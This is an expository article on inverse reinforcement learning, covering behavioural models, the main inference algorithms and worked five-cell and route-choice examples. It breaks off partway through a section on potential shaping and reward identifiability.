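# Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and how far the inferred reward can stand in for the true one

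## The problem of reading an agent's goal from its actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The methods for solving this problem are usually called IRL too. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer already has the behaviour and has to find the reward function. The observed agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and is called the demonstrator here, whether or not it intends to teach.

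The demonstrator pursues a true reward that the observer cannot see, so the observer reconstructs an inferred reward from the demonstrator's behaviour. People want inferred rewards for different purposes, and a reconstruction that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor:

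$$M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$$

A row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is enough to show all the parts. The states are the cells. The actions are to step left, step right or stay, except that an agent at either end cannot step off the row. The dynamics are the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. In this row each action has only one possible outcome from each cell, whereas on an icy road the agent might slip. For example, a step right from cell 2 always ends in cell 3, so $T(3 \mid 2, \text{right}) = 1$.

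The reward function can in general depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. In the row it depends only on the cell the agent occupies. Reward P ("attraction") pays 1 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else:

$$P(4) = 1, \qquad P(0) = P(1) = P(2) = P(3) = 0$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

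A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ throughout.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 2, walks right and then stays in cell 4. At each step, counting from zero, it receives the reward of the cell it is in. Under reward P, it receives 0 at steps 0 and 1, and 1 at every later step. The value is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 0.81/(1 - 0.9) = 8.1$.

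An observer doing IRL has everything in this description except the reward. Sometimes the observer has the whole policy, but more often only a finite record of states and actions, and in some versions the dynamics or the discount factor are unknown too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the goal as finding a reward function as similar as possible to the true one "in some relevant sense", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what that sense should be.

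### From bus engines to machine learning

Economists studied this problem before computer scientists did. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had to decide when to stop repairing each bus's old engine and install a rebuilt one, which cost roughly $8,000. Waiting postponed that expense but raised the risk of a breakdown on the road. Operations researchers had mostly started from the costs in such problems and derived the best replacement rule. In a footnote, Rust says his paper solves the "inverse" problem, because it starts from the replacements and infers the costs that would make them optimal.

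Rust had maintenance records for 162 buses and fitted the model to ten years of monthly data on 104 of them. He wanted to estimate several costs, including the customer goodwill that Zurcher privately believed a breakdown lost, which no ledger records. He could not isolate this cost because, without separate data on running costs and breakdowns, he could infer only the total from Zurcher's replacement decisions.

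Rust's approach grew into dynamic discrete choice, a field of econometrics. In machine learning, work on the problem began with a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount two of Russell's reasons for studying it. One was to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write the reward down. The other was that a reward should transfer to new conditions better than a policy, because a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless even when the goal behind it may still be valid.

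Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formally stated the problem for Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms for it. They wanted to use it to explain natural behaviour and for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. They also encountered a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards all make the observed policy optimal. AI safety later provided another motive, and Owain Evans and a co-author note that Russell, among others, has proposed IRL as a way to learn human values.

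The two traditions developed separately but arrived at nearly the same mathematics, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows in detail. Economists mostly use this mathematics to forecast what people would do under a new tax or regulation, while machine-learning researchers mostly use it to train an agent.

### Behavioural models

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer must assume something about how rewards give rise to behaviour. This assumption is called the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate find that most current inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms use one of three models: exact optimality, softmax choice or maximum causal entropy.

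**Exact optimality.** The demonstrator never takes an action that is worse than another available one. To state this, let $V^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after:

$$V^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} V^*(s',a')\right]$$

An optimal demonstrator picks only actions that maximise $V^*(s,a)$. In cell 2, under reward P, stepping right is worth 8.1, staying put for a step 7.29 and stepping left about 6.56, so the demonstrator always steps right.

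Under this assumption, if the demonstrator lingers in cell 2 even once, the model assigns reward P a probability of exactly zero, however purposeful the rest of the walk was. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economic data, where different people in the same observed state usually make different choices. A model with one best action per state cannot explain this variation.

**Softmax choice.** Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action is possible:

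$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta V^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta V^*(s,a'))}$$

In the model that Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann rationality, the positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. When $\beta$ is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its choices approach optimal ones. Under reward P with $\beta = 1$, an agent in cell 2 steps right with probability 0.60, stays with probability 0.27 and steps left with probability 0.13. With $\beta = 5$, the probability of stepping right rises to 0.98.

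The formula is slightly odd because the values $V^*(s,a)$ are calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step onward, even though it will be just as error-prone then as it is now.

**Maximum causal entropy.** Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the principle behind a model that removes this inconsistency. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

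$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

Here $H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of the choice, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective again has the softmax form, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but with "soft" action values in place of $V^*$. The recursion for these replaces the maximum over next actions with a smoothed version:

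$$V_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(V_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

The agent's future randomness therefore affects the value of its present options. In cell 2 under reward P, with $\alpha = 1$, the probability of stepping right drops from 0.60 to about 0.54, because an agent that will act partly at random later gains less by moving closer now. Skalse and Abate illustrate the idea with two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but someone who sometimes makes mistakes could sensibly prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures that preference.

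*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the entropy bonus is called "causal" because it counts only the randomness in each action given what the agent knows when it acts. The entropy of the whole trajectory would also include the randomness of the environment, so an agent maximising it would lean towards actions just because their outcomes are uncertain, even if they might be risky. The distinction disappears when the dynamics are deterministic, as in the five cells.

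Rawat and Rust wonder why anyone would value randomness for its own sake. Economists explain the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes its best action, but that its reward includes small shocks that it can see and the observer cannot. If these shocks are independent across time and follow the bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of maximum causal entropy. Zurcher, for example, may have known things about an engine that were not in the mileage records. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether an agent is randomising or acting on private information.

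### What an inferred reward is for

Copying the demonstrator is the least demanding use of an inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their method produces a policy whose performance is close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the method may never recover that reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance to the next car, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of the discounted feature totals it accumulates. If the learner's totals match the expert's, the two policies have the same value under any weights, so the learner can match the expert even with the wrong weights. Copying can also matter commercially. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps researchers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million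 trips, and used it to improve route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Explaining behaviour is far more demanding than imitating it. A biologist who asks what an animal is after, or an economist who asks how much weight Zurcher gave to stranding a passenger, wants the inferred reward itself to be right, and imitating the behaviour well doesn't show that it is. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction between imitating an agent and understanding its motives.

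Prediction falls somewhere between the two, depending on how new the setting is. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled drivers' route preferences and used them to infer destinations from partly completed trips. The roads stayed the same, so the reward had only to reproduce the choices drivers make on those roads. Using the reward to predict behaviour under changed dynamics, which researchers call transfer, is harder. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has varied so little, that past data alone could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. This works only if the reward is right about trade-offs that nobody has yet faced. Gleave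 and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, warn that a learned reward may incentivise very different behaviour in even a slightly different environment.

An observer can also use the inferred reward to judge another policy, for instance to check whether a new plan would serve the demonstrator better than its current one. The new plan may lead through states the demonstrator never visits, and the inferred reward has to be right there too. It only needs to rank two policies correctly if the observer just wants to know which is better, but it must also get the size of the gain right if the observer has to weigh that gain against a drawback.

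Arora and Doshi find problems with the simplest ways of scoring an inferred reward. Comparing it number by number with the true reward is misleading, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant changes the numbers but not the optimal policy. Counting the states in which the resulting policy departs from the demonstrator's is also misleading, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the two policies, measured under the true reward. When the demonstrator is optimal, this difference is the regret, the true value lost by following a policy chosen for the inferred reward instead of the best policy. Regret is a sensible score if the inferred reward will be optimised, but it gives no direct guarantee about using that reward to judge a third policy. Computing regret also requires the true reward, which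 is usually unknown in practice.

Finally, an attacker may use the inferred reward of a victim, the agent it is trying to make fail, to plan against that agent. Arora and Doshi mention work on getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. Such an intruder needs to know where the guards will be, so any reward that predicts their movements is enough. An attacker who wants to lure the victim somewhere, or to do it as much harm as possible, has to know how it would respond to circumstances the attacker has arranged and which outcomes it would most want to avoid. In either case, errors in the inferred reward about situations the attack never involves don't matter to the attacker.

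### Two rewards for one walk

Return to the agent that starts in cell 2, walks right and stays in cell 4. Reward P is one explanation of the walk, with cell 4 as the attraction. Reward Q ("flight") is another. For an agent in cell $c$,

$$Q(c) = -\frac{4 - c}{4}$$

so the five cells pay −1, −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. An agent with this reward is getting away from the left end of the row, and cell 4 is simply as far as it can go.

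Under P, only cell 4 gives a reward, and the agent cannot reach it before step 2. To collect all the reward it can, the agent must be in cell 4 from step 2 onward, so it must step right twice and then stay. Under Q, each cell gives a higher reward than the one to its left. The observed walk puts the agent in the rightmost cell it could have reached at every step, so any other path gets a lower reward at some step and never a higher one. The value of the walk under Q is $-0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.25 + 0 + \dots = -0.725$.

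| Path from cell 2 | Value under P | Value under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right at once, then stay in cell 4 | 8.1 | −0.725 |
| Wait one step, then walk right and stay in cell 4 | 7.29 | −1.1525 |
| Step to cell 3 and stay there | 0 | −2.75 |
| Stay in cell 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Walk left, then stay in cell 0 | 0 | −9.275 |

The observed walk is the only optimal path under either reward.

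## How the main inference methods choose one reward

Infinitely many rewards besides P and Q make the walk to cell 4 optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every path optimal. An IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, as well as a behavioural model. The methods also differ in what the observer has to supply, and some need an environment in which to try actions.

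### A linear programme with a margin

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* needs the most information. The observer must know the dynamics and the whole policy $\pi$, and assumes exact optimality. As Arora and Doshi describe the rule, it favours rewards that make the demonstrator's choices clear-cut. In each state, take the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best one, then add up the gaps. Among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, the algorithm returns the one with the largest total, after a deduction for the size of the rewards:

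$$\max_R \; \sum_s \left[V^*(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \neq \pi(s)} V^*(s,a)\right] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

The problem needs a cap on the rewards because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the gaps by ten. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give this reason and describe the $\lambda$ term as a way to get a sparse reward, one that is zero in most states. A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so a standard linear-programming solver can solve the problem.

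In the five cells, suppose the agent steps right from cells 0 to 3 and stays in cell 4, and that no reward may exceed 1 in size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total gap is roughly

$$4.00\,R(4) - 1.56\,R(3) - 0.73\,R(2) - 0.81\,R(1) - 0.90\,R(0)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the method chooses a reward of 1 in cell 4 and −1 everywhere else. With $\lambda = 2$, only the reward in cell 4 gains more than its deduction, so the method chooses exactly reward P. With $\lambda = 5$, it chooses zero everywhere. The demonstrator behaves identically in all three cases, and only the observer's choice of $\lambda$ has changed.

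The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell adapted their method for an observer who has recordings rather than the whole policy by replacing the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features. Choosing a reward by its margin also works badly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, there is often no reward under which imperfect behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

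### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng start from recorded trajectories, a list of features and a way of computing the best policy for any reward. Their method goes as follows:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrator's trajectories.
2. Pick any policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
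4. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin falls below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the demonstrator's totals to within $\epsilon$. The learner follows a mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start and using it throughout.

In a simpler variant, step 3 subtracts the totals of a running blend of earlier policies from the demonstrator's totals and uses the difference as the weights. The five-cell example shows that these weights may reveal little about the reward. Let the features be the discounted time spent in each cell. The observed walk then has totals (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy in the collection stays in cell 2, its totals are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the subtraction gives weights of (0, 0, −9, 0.9, 8.1). The observed walk is the best policy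 for these weights, so the algorithm matches the demonstrator's totals exactly and stops. If the first policy instead walks left and stays in cell 0, the weights are (−8.1, −0.9, 0, 0.9, 8.1), and the match is again exact. The lowest weight falls on cell 2 in the first case and on cell 0 in the second, only because the arbitrary starting policy was different.

This doesn't matter to Abbeel and Ng, who want to match the demonstrator's performance. The number of recordings they need depends on the number of features $k$ and not on the number of states. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

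$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories, provided the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1. With five features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 5,300 walks. The bound covers the worst case, and for an agent that always takes the same walk one recording would do.

### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of policies can produce the same feature totals, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those that reproduce the observed average totals, because it makes some trajectories more likely than others only as far as matching those totals requires.

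Their derivation is short when the dynamics are deterministic. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ their average over the recordings. The problem is to choose probabilities $P(\tau)$ that maximise

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

Attach a vector of multipliers $\theta$ to the feature constraints and a multiplier $\nu$ to the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

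$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \nu = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))$$

The multipliers, introduced to enforce the constraints, also serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

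To find $\theta$, the observer maximises the average log-probability of the recordings, $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average of $f(\tau)$ under the model, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau)$$

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. A feature's weight goes up if the demonstrator collects more of it than the model predicts, and down if the demonstrator collects less. When the gradient reaches zero, the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds.

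### One update by hand

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, and an observer has recorded ten trips.

| Route | Time (tens of minutes) | Toll (pounds) | Observed share of trips | Model's share after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Main road | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Back lanes | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The observed averages are 2.5 for time and 0.6 for the toll. Start with both weights at zero, so that the model gives each route a probability of one third. Its expected averages are 3 and 0.33. The gradient is

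$$(2.5,\ 0.6) - (3,\ 0.33) = (-0.5,\ 0.27)$$

With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new weights. The motorway now has reward $2 \times (-0.5) + 0.27 = -0.73$, the main road −1.5 and the back lanes −2. Exponentiating these rewards gives 0.480, 0.223 and 0.135, and dividing each result by their sum, 0.839, gives the shares in the last column.

After the first update, the predicted shares are already close to the observed ones, but the toll weight is positive, as if the driver enjoyed paying. The motorway is popular and is the only route with a toll, so the first update attributes part of its popularity to the toll. As the time weight falls in later updates, the motorway's speed explains more of its popularity, until the model predicts too many motorway trips and the toll weight is pushed below zero. The weights settle at about −1.10 for time and −0.41 for the toll, where the model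 reproduces the observed shares exactly. These weights imply that the driver would pay about £2.70 to save ten minutes.

If all ten trips had used the motorway, no finite weights would have matched the record, and the updates would never have stopped. Penalising large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues note that the penalty follows from treating the observed averages as uncertain.

### Longer problems and random outcomes

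Ziebart and colleagues modelled taxi routes in Pittsburgh on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The network has too many possible trajectories to list, so they computed the expected totals in two passes. For each segment, a backward pass sums the exponentiated rewards of the ways to continue from it, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass starts from the trip's origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of times a driver uses each segment. Both passes must be repeated after every change to the weights, so each update takes about as much computation as planning the whole task.

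The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so its predictions also differ from those of the softmax choice model. Suppose three routes are equally good, but the first two share their opening stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A softmax chooser has two equally good options at the first junction, so it takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

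The exponential formula fails when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The obvious extension of the formula also multiplies by the probability of each outcome. This treats the successful shortcut as an option the agent can simply select, with $\log 2$ (about 0.69) subtracted from its reward. The model can therefore predict that an agent will take a gamble worth −49.5 on average. Maximum causal entropy avoids this error because its soft values average over outcomes the agent cannot control. The gradient is still the observed feature totals minus the expected ones, but the expected totals now come from the soft policy.

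Gleave and Toyer also show how to replace the weighted features with a neural network $r_\theta$. The update then compares the average derivative of the reward with respect to $\theta$ along observed and predicted trajectories. They warn that the maximum-entropy argument no longer justifies the method, though the method seems to work well in practice.

### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL doesn't have to pick a single reward at all. Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer needs recorded states and actions $D$, the dynamics and a prior $P(R)$ that says how plausible each reward was beforehand. With softmax choice as the behavioural model,

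$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \pi_R(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_R$ is the softmax policy for reward $R$.

In this example, rewards P and Q are the only candidates, they have equal prior probability, and $\beta = 1$. The agent steps right twice from cell 2 and then stays in cell 4 once. Under P these three actions have probabilities 0.60, 0.63 and 0.71, with a product of 0.27. Under Q they have probabilities 0.50, 0.43 and 0.56, with a product of 0.12. The posterior probability of P is therefore 0.69, so the evidence seems to favour attraction (P) over flight (Q).

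But this result depends on the units. Multiplying Q by four makes the rewards in the cells −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The best policy doesn't change, but mistakes now lose more reward, so the model predicts fewer of them. The product rises to 0.40 and the posterior probability of P falls to 0.40. P did better in the first comparison only because its larger numbers implied a more careful agent. If the model had assumed an exactly optimal agent, both rewards would have fitted perfectly and the posterior would have equalled the prior.

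An observer who needs to act can average the rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the best policy for this average also has the highest expected value given the observer's uncertainty. Arora and Doshi describe an extension in which the learner keeps the whole distribution and uses it to ask for more demonstrations in the states where the demonstrator's choice is most uncertain.

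Bayesian IRL requires a lot of computation. Rewards form a continuous space, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled it with a random walk, and each new candidate reward requires solving another planning problem. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small ones with discrete states.

### Adversarial training

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced a method that scales better and doesn't need to know the dynamics. It needs demonstrations and an environment in which the learner can act. The method is called "adversarial" because a policy and a classifier compete during training.

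The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator rather than from the learner's policy $\pi$. It has a special form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The function $f$ is the part it learns. In each round, the learner runs its policy, trains the discriminator to tell its own steps from the demonstrator's, and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward

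$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The last term, averaged over actions, is the entropy bonus from the maximum causal entropy model. The policy therefore learns to maximise $f$ plus entropy.

For instance, suppose the demonstrator steps right in cell 2 with probability 0.9 and the learner does so with probability 0.6, and both visit the cell equally often. When the best discriminator sees a step right, it assigns probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 to the step being the demonstrator's. The learner receives a reward of log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 for that step. Treated as one action, the other choices have probability 0.4 for the learner and 0.1 for the demonstrator, so their reward is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. The learner therefore steps right more often. Once the two policies match, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and $f(s,a)$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's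 action probability.

That logarithm also equals the advantage, the soft value of the action minus the soft value of the state. It transfers poorly to a new setting. If someone changed the row so that the "right" action moved the agent left, $f$ would still reward choosing "right", even though this would now lead away from cell 4.

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function $h$:

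$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Adding $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to a reward is called potential shaping. Over an endless trajectory the discounted additions cancel, leaving only $-h(s_0)$, which the agent's actions don't affect. The shaping term can therefore absorb information about how promising each state is, leaving the reward itself in $g$. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ the value of each state, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further technical condition. They found that the split helped when they retrained agents under changed dynamics.

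The selection rule is therefore to look for a reward that depends only on the state. This rule is wrong for a demonstrator that cares about its actions, for example because some of them are tiring. The rule also cannot separate P from Q if the agent always takes the observed walk, since both depend only on the cell. Only the frequencies of the agent's mistakes could distinguish them, and only if it makes mistakes in the way the model assumes.

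Implementation details can also select a reward unintentionally. Gleave and Toyer report that many implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. If the network's design also keeps rewards positive until then, an agent whose task is to stay upright will learn to do so whatever the demonstrations contain. They cite work showing that a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent movement in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Using fixed-length episodes avoids the problem.

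### When the observer has only recorded data

An adversarial learner keeps producing new behaviour and comparing it with the demonstrator's, but an observer in offline IRL has a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. The observer can still compute the observed totals in the maximum entropy gradient from the records. The expected totals are harder to estimate, because they describe what an agent with the current inferred reward would do, and that agent may do things that nobody recorded.

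If the observer knows the dynamics, it can calculate the expected totals, as Ziebart and colleagues did from their road map. If not, it can estimate the dynamics from the records and plan with that estimate. The estimate is least reliable where there are few records, and a reward may look attractive there because of a wrong prediction about where an action leads.

Importance sampling avoids the need for a model of the dynamics by reweighting trajectories from some other policy. If that policy produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, then in a deterministic world each recording gets the weight

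$$w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{q(\tau)}$$

and the weighted average of the features estimates the expected totals. Relative entropy IRL, which Arora and Doshi describe, uses this technique with trajectories from a baseline policy.

If the extra records in the three-route example come from drivers who used the back lanes 80 per cent of the time and the other two routes 10 per cent each, then after one update a motorway trip gets a weight of 0.480/0.1 = 4.8 and a back-lane trip gets 0.135/0.8 = 0.17. One motorway trip therefore counts for as much as about 28 back-lane trips, so a few unusual records can change the estimate substantially. If the records contain no motorway trips, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

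Guided cost learning, a predecessor of adversarial IRL, reduces this problem by repeatedly retraining the sampling policy on the current inferred reward. This makes the samples more relevant but again requires access to the environment, which also allows mistakes to be corrected. If the inferred reward is too high in an unvisited state, a policy trained on it will visit that state, and the next comparison with the demonstrator will lower the reward there. Offline, the mistake can remain uncorrected until someone uses the reward.

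### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Training a reward and a policy together can be unstable, because changing one changes the training problem for the other. In ordinary reinforcement learning, trust-region methods limit how far a policy may move in one update. Chen (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, applies this idea to the reward. The method builds a local approximation to the likelihood of the demonstrations and uses it to choose reward updates that should never lower the true likelihood. Chen shows that raising this likelihood is equivalent to closing the gap in return between the expert's policy and the policy that the inferred reward induces. A second algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation, is the practical version. This work makes the search more stable but keeps the maximum entropy objective, so it adds no basis for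 choosing between rewards that score equally on that objective.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the reward as a short Python program that takes a state and returns a number, so that people can read and check it. The language model first receives expert and random trajectories and writes a set of candidate programs. Each candidate gets a fitness score, based on the adversarial IRL loss, that is high when the program gives large values to expert states and small values to the others.

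An evolutionary search then improves the candidates. It samples programs, favouring the fitter ones, and the language model rewrites each one after seeing examples of states the program scored badly. The search keeps the best programs from the old and new sets. Next, an agent trains on the winning program for a limited time. Its trajectories are added to the negative examples, since they may expose loopholes, and the cycle repeats. The search can also run on the initial recordings alone, without the agent. In controlled tests on simulated robots, GRACE's rewards trained agents about as well as earlier IRL methods did.

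Writing rewards as code rules out many strange rewards that a neural network could represent, but it doesn't rule out P or Q, which are both one-line programs. Which of them appears among the candidates depends on what the language model tends to write. If a program separates the recordings well but trains agents badly, Sapora and colleagues have an optional step in which the language model reshapes it so that the reward rises steadily along expert trajectories. This makes it even harder to read the result as the demonstrator's goal. Applied to P, which gives no reward before cell 4, the step would produce something much like Q.

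Language models can also be the learners in IRL. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word), so the dynamics are deterministic. The exponential formula therefore applies without the problem of random outcomes, at least until a user or a software tool replies. When the demonstrations are human-written answers, the maximum entropy update raises their reward and lowers the reward of answers the model generates. Generating answers needs no outside environment, so even an observer with a fixed set of demonstrations can estimate both halves of the gradient.

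Developers commonly train reward models on human or AI feedback, as Sapora and colleagues note. The feedback is often a choice between two answers, and the usual model is a softmax choice between them. Gleave and Toyer point out that comparisons can settle questions that demonstrations leave open, because the observer chooses what to ask about, but that answering takes more mental effort.

### What each rule adds to the data

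| Method | What the observer supplies | How it chooses among rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Whole policy, dynamics, cap and penalty | Widest total margin, less a penalty for size |
| Feature matching | Trajectories, features, a planner | No principle; the weights depend on the starting policy |
| Maximum entropy | Trajectories, features, dynamics or samples | Highest likelihood under the least committed model of behaviour |
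| Bayesian IRL | States and actions, dynamics, a prior | Keeps them all, weighted by prior and likelihood |
| Adversarial IRL | Trajectories, an environment | Reward restricted to the state, with shaping split off |
| GRACE | Trajectories, a language model, usually an environment | Fittest program that the language model writes |

Every entry in the last column depends on something other than the demonstrator's behaviour. The walk to cell 4 doesn't show that the agent's options differ sharply in value, that it cares only about where it is, or that a short program describes its goal. The rule for choosing a reward is therefore a convention unless the observer has good outside reasons to believe one of these things, as with a delivery robot whose maker rewards it only for arriving.

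Maximum entropy has the strongest justification of these methods. Gleave and Toyer use game theory to show that if an adversary may pick any true distribution consistent with the observed totals, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for poor forecasts. This is a good reason to use the method for predicting behaviour. However, the argument takes the list of features as given and concerns the forecast rather than the motive. In the example of the three routes, a model without the toll feature would still produce the least committed forecast its one feature allowed, but it would attribute all of the driver's behaviour to time.

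Data can at least show which rule predicts better. Ziebart and colleagues compared three models on 7,403 held-out taxi trips. The most likely route under maximum entropy shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 77 per cent for a softmax choice model and 75 per cent for a margin method. But the test trips used the same Pittsburgh roads as the training trips, so two rewards that made the same predictions on those roads would have scored the same, even if their predictions for a new road differed.

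## Mathematical results on which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart

From unlimited recordings of a demonstrator, such as an endless supply of taxi trips in Pittsburgh, an observer could learn only the demonstrator's policy, including how often it makes each mistake. Identifiability is the extent to which such data would single out one reward function. They almost never do, and because they only narrow the reward down to a set, the reward is called partially identifiable. How an observer can safely use a reward from that set depends on what the rewards in it have in common.

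### Why potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies

Potential shaping, which Fu and colleagues used to split off part of their learned reward, is the most important source of ambiguity. Choose any function $c$ of the state and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + c(s) - \gamma\, c(s')$$

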